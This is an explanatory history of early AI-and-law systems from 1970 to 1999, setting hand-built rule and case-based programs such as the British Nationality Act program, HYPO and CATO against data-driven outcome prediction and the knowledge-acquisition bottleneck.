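# Hand-Built Legal Knowledge Systems and Early Data-Driven Outcome Prediction in Law

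## What does it mean to predict a legal case, and what is the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck?

AI and law is the field in which researchers build computer models of legal reasoning and court decisions. Between 1970 and the end of the 1990s, they wrote programs that took a description of a dispute and returned an answer, such as which side would win or whether a statute applied. Some researchers wrote the legal knowledge into the program by hand, as rules or as structured descriptions of past cases. Others collected decided cases and used statistical procedures to find how the facts related to the outcomes. Much of the argument between the two groups was about how slow and expensive it is to write down lawyers' knowledge in a form a program can use, a limit usually called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

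### What a decided case contains

A court's judgment is written in prose, and for most programs of this period someone first had to break it into parts. The relevant parts are the facts, the issues (the disputed questions the court had to settle), the outcome and the reasons. Suppose a dog bites a visitor, who sues the owner and wins. The bite is a fact, whether the owner is liable is the issue, judgment for the visitor is the outcome, and the reasons are the rule the judge applied to reach that outcome.

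In 1987 Carole Hafner, a computer scientist who worked on legal search, drew up a fuller list, which is summarised in *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers* (Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, 2012). She also recorded the procedural context, such as whether the case was an appeal and on what grounds. This context can change what an outcome means. If a defendant wins only because the plaintiff brought too little evidence, that win is poor support for a later defendant with similar facts whose case is decided on its merits. In *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) credit this point to Hafner and her co-author Donald Berman, and complain that even recent prediction work often reduces the outcome to whether a party won.

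### How statutes and precedents bear on a new case

Statutes, the laws that a legislature passes, are mostly conditional rules under which a certain consequence follows if certain facts hold. Precedents are earlier decisions that are relevant to a later one. In common-law countries such as Britain, Australia and the United States, a court must follow the earlier decisions of sufficiently senior courts in similar cases. Lawyers in the civil-law systems of continental Europe also respect high-court decisions, but they tend to condense them into general interpretations of the written code and give less weight to the facts of each case.

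Popple (1992), in *SHYSTER and the Authorization of Copyright Infringement*, describes how a common-law lawyer uses statutes and past cases together. (SHYSTER was his program for giving opinions on case law.) The lawyer looks at the facts of the new case, works out which statutes apply and applies them. If a statute does not fully define a term, the lawyer looks to past cases for its meaning. The lawyer argues that the cases whose results would help the client have no legally significant differences from the new case, and looks for such differences in the cases with unwelcome results, which is called distinguishing a precedent.

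*Generating Legal Arguments* dismisses as completely unworkable the old view that each precedent stands for one fixed rule, which a programmer could write down like a section of a statute. An example from Aikenhead (1996), in *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law*, helps to show why. Four cases share the features A, B and C. Case 1 also has D, case 2 has E, case 3 has F and case 4 has G. Lawyers regard case 2 as analogous to case 1, so they must think E is relevantly similar to D. They do not regard case 3 as analogous to case 1, so F must differ from D in some way that matters. Whether case 4 is analogous to case 1 depends on whether G is more like D or more like F, and someone has to judge that because the first three cases don't settle it.

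### Open texture

The same difficulty arises inside statutes. A legal term has open texture when its definition does not settle whether it applies to new facts. Aikenhead illustrates this with section 91(1) of the Crimes Act 1958 of Victoria, Australia, which makes it an offence for a person away from home to have "any article for use in the course of or in connexion with any burglary". It is unclear whether an ordinary tool box counts, because a burglar or a plumber could use everything in it. The rule is clear, and a program could store it in one line, but somebody must decide whether this tool box is "for use in" burglary before the program can apply it.

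The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the term "open texture" into legal theory in 1961. He held that every legal rule has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding penumbra of debatable cases, which deduction alone cannot settle. Bench-Capon and Visser explain in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems* that this worried the people who built legal programs because those programs relied mainly on deduction. Some builders restricted their programs to easy cases, though telling an easy case from a hard one is itself a legal skill. Others left the open-textured questions to the user, as in the British Nationality Act program, a well-known set of rules drawn from a statute. Such a program treats "aged over 65 years" and "showed good cause for late claim" as the same sort of yes-or-no question, although only the first has an answer that anyone could look up.

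### Predicting, deciding and arguing

Working on a legal case can mean at least three different tasks for a program. In the tool box example, predicting the outcome means estimating whether the court will convict. Deciding the case means settling, with authority and for reasons, whether the court ought to convict. Arguing a side means making the best case for the client, whether that is the prosecution or the defence.

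Predicting, deciding and arguing a case have different standards of success. A prediction is good if the court rules as predicted, whatever method was used. A decision has to rest on reasons that the law accepts and that a higher court can review. An argument can be excellent even if the court rejects it.

Prediction can also use information that legal argument cannot. *Models for Predicting Legal Outcomes* (Ashley, 2017) describes prediction programs that have used features ranging from the names of the judges and law firms to historical trends in decisions. The judge's name may well improve a forecast, but an advocate could not cite it as a reason to acquit, nor could a judge give it as a ground of decision.

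One tradition in legal theory minimizes the gap. In 1897 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Casswell, in the *Ottawa Law Review*, treats the remark as typical of the more extreme American legal realists, who held that court decisions were the only source of law. On that view, predicting decisions well enough amounts to knowing the law. But the view suits a lawyer advising a client much better than it suits a judge, who can hardly decide a case by predicting their own decision.

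Some writers nevertheless wanted machines to decide cases. Anthony D'Amato, an American law professor, suggested in 1977 that a jury could find the facts and a computer could then return a number between −1 and 1, where a positive number meant that the plaintiff won. Human judges would review only the results close to zero. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected that a computer might reach correct decisions, but always on grounds that no human should accept. His objection does not apply to prediction, because a forecast is not binding on anyone.

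Most researchers in AI and law had more modest goals than D'Amato and wanted programs that could give advice or make arguments. HYPO and CATO, two American programs that reason with precedents, produced arguments for and against, as Sartor, Schilder and Wyner note. CATO was a tutoring system for law students and did not predict outcomes. People still confuse advice, argument and prediction, partly because researchers use one to test another. *A Brief History of the Changing Roles of Case Prediction* lists, as one use of prediction, showing that a model of legal reasoning is reasonable.

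In 1987 Anne Gardner, whose own program analysed exam questions in contract law, wrote that programs that predict decisions from a database were not AI, because legal rules had no role in them and mathematics replaced traditional reasoning. Popple replied that a program that successfully predicts judges' decisions is at least arguably intelligent, whatever its method. He may be right about the word "intelligent", but Gardner's description of the programs is still accurate, and it leaves open what a lawyer can do with a correct forecast that comes without legal reasons.

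### Where the bottleneck idea came from

An expert system is a program that reasons with explicitly written knowledge, usually rules, to do a task that normally takes a specialist. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) emphasizes that these programs apply a substantial amount of knowledge from a specific area of expertise. That emphasis goes back to Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford, which had been building programs for chemistry and medicine since 1965. Its DENDRAL program worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and its MYCIN program diagnosed infections and recommended drugs.

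Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded from these projects that a program's performance depended mainly on the specialist knowledge inside it and only secondarily on how clever or general its method of inference was. He called the acquisition of that knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building programs for practical use. Much of what experts know consists of good guesses and good practice that no textbook records, and they cannot simply recite it, because an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". A second person, whom Feigenbaum called the knowledge engineer, has to draw it out by working through many specific problems with the expert.

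The claim is that progress depends more on the supply of expert knowledge in usable form than on computing power or better logic. Acquiring that knowledge can still be quick, as it was for Feigenbaum's opening example, PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Its builders extracted 55 rules from one expert with the help of 100 patients' cases, then compared the program with the expert on 150 other cases. The two agreed in roughly 90 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement. The work took less than 50 hours of contact with the expert and less than ten person-weeks of the engineers' time. But PUFF had advantages that a legal program would lack. The engineers reused MYCIN's inference machinery, and most of the input came from an instrument, whereas no instrument can measure whether a tool box is for use in burglary.

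Aikenhead distinguishes two complaints about rule-based legal systems that the word "bottleneck" can blur. The first is that these systems take too long to build and maintain, because the builders must code every rule explicitly, debug the whole system and repeat the process whenever the law changes. The second is that some knowledge cannot be expressed as rules at all. He reports that when a problem requires weighing many factors, experts often reach a conclusion first and fit the rules to it afterwards. More money would ease only the first problem, while a method that learned from cases might in principle help with both.

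The idea of getting around the bottleneck by learning from data is as old as the term. Feigenbaum used the phrase "the bottleneck problem" in his account of META-DENDRAL, a program that inferred rules of chemical analysis from measurements of molecules with known structures. Its rules rivalled those his group had obtained from experts, and for one family of complex molecules it found rules that chemists had not yet fully worked out.

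### Knowledge written by people and knowledge fitted to cases

In the first of the two families of systems in this history, people write the knowledge as rules or as descriptions of past cases in terms of factors. Factors are stereotyped fact patterns that favour one side. Hunter (1996) observes that lawyers find such explicit systems fairly easy to use, since law schools teach law in much the same style.

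The other family fits its knowledge to past cases. Its typical product is a classifier, a program that assigns a case to a category such as "plaintiff wins". The classifier learns from one collection of cases, the training set, and its builders then score it on a separate collection, the test set. The sets must be separate because a program that had merely memorised its training cases would score perfectly on them and might still be useless on new ones. Hand-built systems also need testing on separate cases, and PUFF's 150 fresh cases served as its test set. The two kinds of classifier that matter most here are the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the outcome of the most similar past case or cases, and the neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known results.

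Fitting still requires people to choose which facts to record, read every judgment and fill in the values. Santosh and colleagues note that the early experiments needed a good deal of this labour. Every training case also needs a known outcome, and Aikenhead points out that this is impossible to supply in some legal applications. But the builder does not have to say how the recorded facts combine to produce a result.

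### From 1970 to 1999

*AI and Law*, by Rissland, Ashley and Loui, gives a short history of the field, focusing mostly on systems that use knowledge written by hand. Santosh and colleagues give the dates of most of the systems fitted to data, and Popple gives the date of Alan Tyree's work on the similarity of cases.

| Year | Event | Source of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Buchanan and Headrick discuss computer models of legal reasoning in the *Stanford Law Review* | Proposal only |
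| 1974 | Mackaay and Robillard classify case outcomes with nearest-neighbour methods | Fitted to cases |
| 1977 | McCarty describes TAXMAN, a program for corporate tax law | Written by people |
| 1977 | Tyree publishes *The Geometry of Case Law*, which treats the similarity of cases mathematically | Fitted to cases |
| 1977 | Feigenbaum writes of "the bottleneck problem" | Not a legal system |
| 1981 | By this year Waterman and Peterson have an expert system for settling product liability claims | Written by people |
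| 1984 | Rissland and Ashley first report on HYPO | Written by people |
| 1986 | Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues publish the British Nationality Act program | Written by people |
| 1987 | The first International Conference on AI and Law meets in Boston | Both families |
| 1989–1995 | Philipps, Bochereau, Bench-Capon, Pannu and others train neural networks on legal outcomes | Fitted to cases |
| 1997 | Aleven's thesis describes CATO | Written by people |
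| 1999 | Stranieri and colleagues publish Split Up, on dividing property after divorce | Both combined |

Researchers were using statistics to study court decisions before legal expert systems ran into the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Political scientists such as Fred Kort and Stuart Nagel were doing so in the 1950s and 1960s. Mackaay and Robillard published three years before TAXMAN appeared in the *Harvard Law Review* and about seven years before Waterman and Peterson had their expert system, so they can hardly have been reacting to disappointment with such systems. The bottleneck did contribute to the later interest in neural networks. By the 1990s legal expert systems had delivered less than their builders had predicted, and one attraction of a program that learned was that it might get past the bottleneck. Neural networks did not end the use of hand-written knowledge, since CATO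 came after most of them.

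## How did hand-built systems reach a conclusion and explain it?

The British Nationality Act program and HYPO are the best-known examples of two designs. The nationality program stores a statute as rules and deduces whether a person is a British citizen. HYPO stores past cases and uses them to generate arguments for both sides of a new dispute, without determining which side should win.

### A statute written as rules

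In the summer of 1983 a group at Imperial College London began translating the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain that the Act suited an experiment because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law yet. The Act was also controversial, and they hoped a formal version might clear up some of the argument.

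Section 1(1) gives citizenship to a person born in the United Kingdom after commencement, the date on which the Act came into force, if the mother or father is then a British citizen or settled in the country. In simplified form, the rules for it look like this:

```
acquires(X, D, section 1(1))   if   born_in_UK(X)
                               and  birth_date(X, D)
                               and  on_or_after_commencement(D)
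                               and  has_qualifying_parent(X, D)

has_qualifying_parent(X, D)    if   parent(Z, X) and citizen(Z, D)
has_qualifying_parent(X, D)    if   parent(Z, X) and settled(Z, D)
```

X and Z stand for any people and D for any date. Each rule has exactly one conclusion and any number of conditions. Logicians call this form a Horn clause, and the programming language Prolog can run it directly. The "or" in the statute has become two rules with the same conclusion.

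The group revised these rules as they worked through the Act. Their first version concluded only that X was a citizen. Then they reached section 1(3), which applies to people who are not citizens under subsections (1) or (2), so the program had to record the section under which someone acquired citizenship, and the date. Under section 47, a child can become legitimate when the parents marry, and the Act treats a man as the "father" only of his legitimate children. Even "Z is a parent of X" therefore needed a date, and the group had to change every rule that mentioned parents.

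### From the question to the facts

The program works backwards from the question, a procedure called backward chaining. It looks for a rule whose conclusion would answer the question and treats that rule's conditions as new questions. It repeats this until it reaches facts that it has stored, can calculate or must ask the user for. Sergot and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Peter, who was born on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984.

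1. A general rule makes Peter a citizen on that date if he is alive, acquired citizenship on or before it and has not lost it since.
2. To show that he acquired citizenship, the program tries section 1(1). The user confirms that he was born in the United Kingdom and gives his date of birth, and the program works out that this falls after commencement on 1 January 1983.
3. The remaining condition is a qualifying parent. The program asks who Peter's father is, and the user answers William.
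4. William must have been a citizen on the day of Peter's birth. He was born in 1952, so section 1(1) cannot help him, but section 11(1) made British citizens of people who already held the older citizenship of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had the right to live in the country. The user confirms that William met both conditions.
5. The user also confirms that Peter has never renounced his citizenship or been deprived of it. The program concludes that he is a citizen under section 1(1).

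The user can type "why" instead of answering any of these questions. When the program asks for the name of Peter's father, typing "why" displays the chain of rules that led to the question. A father is a parent, a parent who was a citizen on 3 May 1983 would qualify, a qualifying parent would give Peter citizenship under section 1(1), and that would answer the original question. After the program reaches a conclusion, the user can type "how" to see the rule behind it and the conditions the program established, and can then ask "how" about any of those conditions.

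These explanations required little extra programming. The "why" command prints the program's unfinished questions, which it has to track anyway, and the "how" command prints the finished proof.

Some conditions in the Act, such as being of good character, are too vague for this treatment. The group took the simplest approach and assumed that a vague condition holds, then stated it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

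### When failure to prove something counts as disproof

Step 5 in Peter's case requires showing that he has not lost his citizenship. Horn clauses cannot have negative conclusions, so the program uses negation as failure, which treats "not Q" as true when every way of showing Q has failed. This is safe if the program has all the relevant information, since any fact it cannot establish must then be false. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption.

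The convention works well for rules with exceptions. Section 11(1) grants citizenship subject to the exclusions in section 11(2), and the program applies the general rule whenever it fails to show that an exclusion covers the person, much as a lawyer would.

A program that treats a statement as false whenever it cannot prove it can wrongly deny citizenship to an abandoned baby. Section 1(2) of the British Nationality Act 1981 treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as having been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". The natural translation has two negatives, making the baby a citizen if the program cannot show that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either of them qualified. It therefore concludes that neither did, and treats the contrary as shown.

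- The program tries to show that the baby has a qualifying parent, and fails.
- By negation as failure, it concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
- It has now shown "the contrary", so it refuses citizenship under section 1(2).

The Act requires the opposite result. Ignorance about the parents is supposed to help the child, and here it defeats the claim.

Sergot and colleagues repaired the rule by specifying how to show the contrary. Someone must identify both parents and show that neither was a citizen or settled when the baby was born. If either parent remains unknown, the baby is a citizen. They could not fully define "was not a British citizen" and "was not settled", because the Act contained too many possibilities, so they left those questions for the program's user to answer. They described this as not entirely satisfactory.

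They also noticed a gap in the Act. If the parents turn up later and neither qualified, the earlier conclusion has to be withdrawn, but the Act has no provision for this. An ordinary reader could easily miss the problem, which is a decent argument for building such a system.

### Where the rules run out

Sergot and colleagues said they had not tackled the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. Their method needs an answer for every condition, but lawyers often disagree about whether a condition holds. Two American projects tried to build programs that could deal with that disagreement.

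Anne Gardner's contract-law program dealt with offer and acceptance. Bench-Capon (2017), in *HYPO's legacy*, says it began with rules and turned to cases when "the rules ran out". It treated a question as hard if the rules and examples gave no answer or conflicting ones, and it left hard questions for a lawyer to settle. This avoids forcing a yes or no that the rules and examples don't support, but its usefulness depends on how well the program can tell which questions are hard.

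Thorne McCarty's original TAXMAN worked from rules, much as the nationality program did. His later TAXMAN II was meant for concepts that the courts were still arguing about. It represented such a concept by a prototype, or settled example, and the ways a lawyer might stretch that example to cover something new. Two competing theories could then start from different prototypes and reach opposite results. McCarty used this approach to model *Eisner v. Macomber*, a 1920 case in which the US Supreme Court divided over whether new shares given to existing shareholders were taxable income.

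### HYPO: comparing cases along dimensions

HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley built at the University of Massachusetts, starts from cases in American trade secret law. Under this law, a business can sue a competitor that misuses valuable information the business made reasonable efforts to keep secret. The competitor usually replies that it could get the information legitimately or developed the product independently.

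The program must first identify which cases are alike, and everyday resemblance is a poor guide. Bench-Capon cites a famous line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to an automobile because all of them were dangerous but did not look it.

HYPO therefore compares cases along dimensions, which are legally significant aspects of a dispute that can favour one side to a greater or lesser degree. Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, list three parts of a dimension: prerequisites, which determine whether it applies to a case; a focal slot, which is the fact that makes a side stronger or weaker; and a range, which records the direction of the effect. For the dimension about disclosing secrets, the focal slot is the number of outsiders the plaintiff told, and a larger number weakens the plaintiff's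 position. By 1990 HYPO had 13 dimensions and 33 cases.

When HYPO receives a new dispute, it works out which dimensions apply and retrieves every past case that shares at least one of them. It then sorts those cases by how closely they match. One precedent is more on point than another if it shares everything with the new case that the other shares, and something else as well. In symbols, if N is the set of dimensions in the new case, precedent P is more on point than precedent Q when

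Q ∩ N ⊊ P ∩ N.

The symbol ⊊ means "is a proper subset of". A precedent is most on point if no other precedent is more on point by this test. In one of Ashley's examples, a precedent that shares three dimensions with the new case is no more on point than one that shares two, because the two are not among the three. HYPO cannot rank these precedents against each other, so it places them on separate branches of a diagram called a claim lattice.

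HYPO builds an argument from the lattice in three steps. One side cites a precedent it wants the court to follow. The other side responds by distinguishing that precedent, citing a counterexample, or both. The first side then rebuts the response. Ashley and Rissland illustrate these steps with a dispute based on *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*, in which Crown had disclosed its design for a hydraulic power pack to several outsiders.

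HYPO first produces an argument for the defendant, citing *Midland-Ross*, where the defendant won after the plaintiff disclosed its secrets. Its response for the plaintiff, Crown, is that the *Midland-Ross* plaintiff told 100 outsiders while Crown told only a few, and that the plaintiff in *Data General* won despite telling 6,000. Its rebuttal for the defendant is that those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret, while Crown's outsiders had not.

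HYPO can then change the facts to test what would strengthen one side's argument. If the outsiders Crown dealt with had also promised secrecy, *Data General* would become the most on-point case and the plaintiff's position would be much stronger. Crown's lawyer would then know to ask whether any of them had signed a confidentiality agreement.

Ashley and Rissland point out that the real court in *Crown Industries* also relied on *Midland-Ross*. This is encouraging, but it is one example, and HYPO had few cases to choose from.

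### CATO: factors and what they are for

After moving to Pittsburgh, Ashley built CATO with Vincent Aleven. CATO replaced HYPO's dimensions with factors, which are either present or absent in a case. It had 26 factors and 148 analysed cases.

Factors make cases easy to compare, but they hide some judgements. HYPO's dimension for security measures has eight points, from minimal precautions to confidentiality agreements with employees. CATO has one factor for taking security measures and another for taking none. As Bench-Capon notes, with factors the person who codes the case decides where a dimension stops helping one side and begins to help the other, and the program cannot argue about that decision.

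Students using CATO had to learn that many differences between two cases do not help their side. *Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* (Desai and Ashley, 2002) illustrates this with a dispute about a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade. Its inventor sued the Jack Daniel's distillery, and his side cites a case that Boeing won as plaintiff. A student acting for the distillery might point out that the distillery's drink was identical to the inventor's, while the Boeing case had no such similarity. But this difference gives the inventor a reason to win that Boeing did not have. For the defendant, a useful distinction is a factor favoring the defendant that appears only in the new case, or a factor favoring the plaintiff that appears only in the precedent.

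CATO also links its factors to broader legal reasons in a hierarchy, with issues at the top, such as whether the information was valuable. The hierarchy helps a lawyer play down a difference between a precedent and a new case. If the precedent has a helpful factor that the new case lacks, but another factor in the new case supports the same reason, the difference may not matter much. If there is no such factor, the other side can emphasise the difference.

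### An example with four factors

A small invented dispute shows how these pieces fit together. It uses four of CATO's factors:

- **S**: the plaintiff took security measures (favours the plaintiff).
- **A**: the defendant signed a confidentiality agreement (favours the plaintiff).
- **D**: the plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations with the defendant (favours the defendant).
- **R**: a competitor could reverse engineer the product, that is, work out the secret by taking it apart (favours the defendant).

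| Case | S | A | D | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | yes | yes | yes | no | Plaintiff |
| P2 | yes | no | yes | yes | Defendant |
| P3 | no | no | yes | no | Defendant |
| New case | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? |

P1 shares {S, A, D} with the new case, P2 shares {S, D, R} and P3 shares only {D}. P1 and P2 both share D and more, so they are more on point than P3. Neither of their sets contains the other, because only P1 shares A and only P2 shares R. P1 and P2 are therefore both most on point, and they had opposite outcomes.

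Suppose the plaintiff opens by citing P1 to argue that a business that protected its information and obtained a confidentiality agreement should win, even though it revealed the information in negotiations. The defendant responds that P1 is different because nobody could have reverse engineered the product in that case. It also cites P2, an equally on-point counterexample in which the plaintiff had taken security measures and still lost. In rebuttal, the plaintiff says that the defendant in P2 had never signed a confidentiality agreement, while the current defendant has. It can also argue that the disclosure doesn't prevent it from winning, since the plaintiff in P1 made the same kind of disclosure and won.

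If the defendant opens, it cites P2 and argues that a plaintiff who disclosed its information in negotiations, and whose product could be reverse-engineered, should lose despite its security measures. The plaintiff distinguishes P2 by pointing to the confidentiality agreement and cites P1 as an equally on-point counterexample. The defendant rebuts by distinguishing P1, where reverse engineering was not possible.

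The defendant would be unwise to rely on P3. The plaintiff could distinguish it on two grounds, because the plaintiff in P3 had neither security measures nor an agreement. The current plaintiff could then cite P1 as a counterexample that is more on point.

CATO's hierarchy gives the lawyers slightly more to argue. Bench-Capon's table of factors and issues puts R under whether the information was valuable, and S, A and D under other issues, so the plaintiff has nothing with which to play down R. The table puts A under two issues, efforts to maintain secrecy and the existence of a confidential relationship. The defendant can play down A on the first issue by pointing out that the plaintiff in P2 had also tried to maintain secrecy, through its security measures, but has no similar answer on the confidential relationship.

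None of this settles who should win, and a later way of writing precedents shows why. Bench-Capon describes how Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor turned each precedent into a priority between the two sides' reasons. In P1, {S, A} outweighs {D}, and in P2, {D, R} outweighs {S}. The new case depends on whether {S, A} outweighs {D, R}, which neither priority settles. Without the agreement, the new case would have the same factors as P2 and the defendant should win. If reverse engineering were impossible, it would match P1 and the plaintiff should win. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the agreement matters more than the possibility of reverse engineering.

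Gaps like this are normal. CATO's 26 factors divide evenly between the sides, so each side has 2¹³, or 8,192, possible combinations of factors, which makes about 67 million possible pairings. The outcomes of some pairings follow from others, but Bench-Capon concludes that the available precedents still could not settle them all. HYPO and CATO were designed to produce arguments for cases that fall in these gaps. Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus later adapted the approach to forecast winners, in a program called issue-based prediction.

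### Two senses of "faithful"

People often praise hand-built systems for their faithful explanations. "Faithful" can mean either that the explanation reports the steps the program actually took or that the program's rules and case descriptions match the law.

These systems are faithful in the first sense because their explanations come directly from the steps that produced the result. The nationality program prints the rules it used to reach its answer. When CATO distinguishes P1 because of R, it has compared two lists of factors and found R in only one of them.

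The design does not guarantee that an explanation also justifies the result. With the faulty rule for abandoned babies, the nationality program would refuse citizenship to a child who was entitled to it, and "how" would print an accurate account of the refusal. That account would not justify the refusal, because the law does not support the rule. But a lawyer who read it could compare the rule with section 1(2) and find the mistake.

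Sergot and colleagues accepted that there was no rigorous way to prove that their rules matched the Act. They kept the rules close to its wording so that people could check them, and revised them by trial and error. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help, and the group ran only a limited number of tests. They knowingly departed from the text in some places. For example, the Act treats an abandoned baby as meeting the conditions for citizenship at birth, but the program dates the citizenship from the day someone finds the baby, because the date of birth may be unknown. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022) describes the program as a proof of concept, and Bench-Capon and colleagues call it a feasibility study with ad hoc solutions. Both descriptions seem fair, and the group never intended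 to build a fully working system.

Case-based programs have the same weakness in a different place. If the person coding the new trade-secret dispute overlooks the reverse engineering, the coded dispute becomes identical to P1 and the plaintiff appears to have an easy win, even though every comparison the program reports is correct. Aleven and Ashley (1995), in *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, also concede that lawyers are not restricted to a fixed list of factors and can invent new ways of describing the facts.

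A study with 17 first-semester law students gave some evidence that CATO's arguments were good. The program's answers to the argument-making questions scored 68 per cent on the first test and 78 per cent on the second. The two groups of students averaged 52 and 56 per cent on the first test, and 41 and 46 per cent on the second. But the students were beginners, and a good mark for an argument doesn't show that a court would accept it.

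A program that matches the law can also become outdated. If Parliament amends section 1, the nationality program's explanations will still show accurately how it reached its answers, but those answers may be wrong.

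## Why did hand-built systems need so much expert work?

The contents of a hand-built system usually took the most work. Builders could buy the reasoning software ready-made, as a "shell" to which they added their own rules. But someone still had to find out what the experts knew, choose concepts to express it in, decide how to handle vague terms, code the precedents, find the mistakes and update everything when the law changed. For business systems outside law, *Expert systems in UK business* puts the typical effort at three months to two years of one person's work, excluding maintenance.

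### The Latent Damage system

Latent damage is damage that stays hidden at first, such as a fault in a building's foundations. The law on how long a victim has to sue is complicated, because the time limit might run out before anyone notices the fault. In 1988 the lawyers Phillip Capper and Richard Susskind published *Latent Damage Law*, a Butterworths book with a program on two floppy disks that guides users through this law. The statute was only six pages long, according to Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, but the program also covered case law on negligence.

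Susskind estimated that a competent lawyer would need five to ten hours to understand the Act, but could get an answer from the program in five to ten minutes. Bench-Capon (1989), in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, thinks this may understate the program's value. The program's answers sometimes surprised Capper, who had co-written the first book on the statute, but on reflection he decided they were right. However, Susskind's figures are a builder's estimate of the time a user would save, and they exclude the time spent building the program. Those six pages required the attention of one of the few people who knew the subject well, and the program still left the hard questions to its user, who had to be a lawyer familiar with negligence.

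### Getting knowledge out of experts

Experts like Capper were hard to recruit. In *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*, an article that grew out of his 1990 report to the Council of Europe, Susskind complains that few experts would give a project the long hours it needed, because they could bill clients for that time instead. Knowledge engineers were also scarce, because the job required training in both law and computing. They had no standard method, so each team met obstacles that others had already overcome.

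Some systems needed knowledge that law books did not contain. Waterman and Peterson (1985), in *Evaluating Civil Claims*, wanted to model how people settle product liability claims, which depends on the claim's value as well as who is legally in the right. They had to study how lawyers and insurance adjusters valued claims, devise a scheme for organising the facts and issues, and then write a large set of rules to fill it in.

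Experts' accounts of how they work can be unreliable. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of methods for acquiring knowledge, warns that builders tended to put too much trust in textbooks and in experts' own descriptions of how they solve problems. Aikenhead similarly claims that experts often reach a conclusion first and fit the rules to it afterwards. He takes this claim from Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, a general book about AI, so it is weak evidence about lawyers in particular. If it is true of lawyers, even a careful knowledge engineer may record a lawyer's justification for an answer and miss how the lawyer reached it.

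How much that matters depends on what the program is for. Bench-Capon imagines an immigration official who has learned to guess people's nationality from their accent, dress and bearing. A program that used those cues might be very accurate, but like the judge's name, they are not legal reasons. The lawyer's after-the-fact rules may well be legal reasons, but they would be a poor guide for a program meant to reproduce the lawyer's judgement in difficult cases.

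### Choosing concepts and settling vague terms

Someone had to decide what the rules would be about before anyone could write them. Deedman's *Building rule-based expert systems in case-based law* describes a system on nervous shock, the part of negligence law that deals with psychological injury. This law came from decided cases, with no statute to translate, so Deedman had to analyse what he called its deep structure, relying on the knowledge of one law professor, J. C. Smith. Susskind listed eleven tasks in which legal theory had helped with the Latent Damage system, including deciding where one rule ends and the next begins, and working out which law was valid at which time. In *Legal Theory and Legal KBS*, Bench-Capon (1994) accepts that training in legal theory may have helped Susskind and Capper but doubts that other builders need it.

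Open-textured terms were harder, because even the experts could not write complete rules for them. Under British social security law, late claims for benefit failed unless the claimant showed "good cause" for the delay. Case law established that being housebound through illness was good cause, unless the claimant lived with someone who could reasonably be expected to send in the claim. Bench-Capon supposes that past cases show a twelve-year-old can be expected to post it and a three-year-old cannot. An official whose claimant lives with a six-year-old then has no rule that settles the case.

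The builder can add a rule about six-year-olds, but that settles only one more situation. Popple (1990), in *Legal Expert Systems*, points out that the new rules will probably also contain open-textured terms, such as "reasonably be expected" here. Leaving the question to the user saves the encoding work, but it suits only users who know enough law to answer, and Popple thinks it makes the program less useful.

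### Coding the precedents

Programs that reasoned with cases needed fewer general rules, but someone had to read every case. CATO had 148 cases and 26 factors, so someone had to choose the factors and then make 3,848 yes-or-no entries.

Some builders automated part of the expert's work. FINDER, a program by Alan Tyree and his colleagues on disputes over lost property, calculated how much weight to give each fact after an expert had picked the important cases and the facts that mattered in them. The builders of PROLEXS, a Dutch system on landlord and tenant law, set such weights by hand. In both systems, a person had to turn the judgments into lists of facts.

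### Finding the mistakes

A program can give a wrong answer for several reasons. The expert may hold inconsistent views or may have explained them badly. The programmer may have misunderstood the explanation or coded it wrongly. The facts of the case may also be wrong. *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning* (Morris, 2020) describes the expert and the programmer having to work out together which of these has happened. Capper found that even a correct answer can need the same investigation if it surprises people.

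Popple defends rules that nobody can prove correct on the grounds that lawyers can't check their own reading of a statute either. That is fair, but a mistake in a published program affects everyone who uses it, not just one lawyer's clients.

Computers can help search for mistakes. Morris encoded part of Canadian copyright law and had a program try 104 combinations of owner, manufacturer, seller and licence. In about 30 seconds it found three in which someone with an exclusive licence could not enforce it, including the situation in a 2007 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. A person still had to recognise that these results came from the law rather than a coding error. A larger search, of 8,280 combinations, ran for hours without finishing. Morris suspected an error in his own program but had no time to fix it, so he abandoned that part of the experiment.

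### When the law changes

Bench-Capon, who had worked at the Department of Health and Social Security, gives an example of how quickly an encoded rule could go out of date. One British benefit was for married women who were too ill to do "a substantial amount of their normal household duties". Officials applied the phrase so differently that a Tribunal of Commissioners had to issue a definitive interpretation. The ruling was more generous than policymakers had intended, so the legislation was amended to restore the original policy. A program that covered the benefit in detail would have needed revising after the ruling and again after the amendment.

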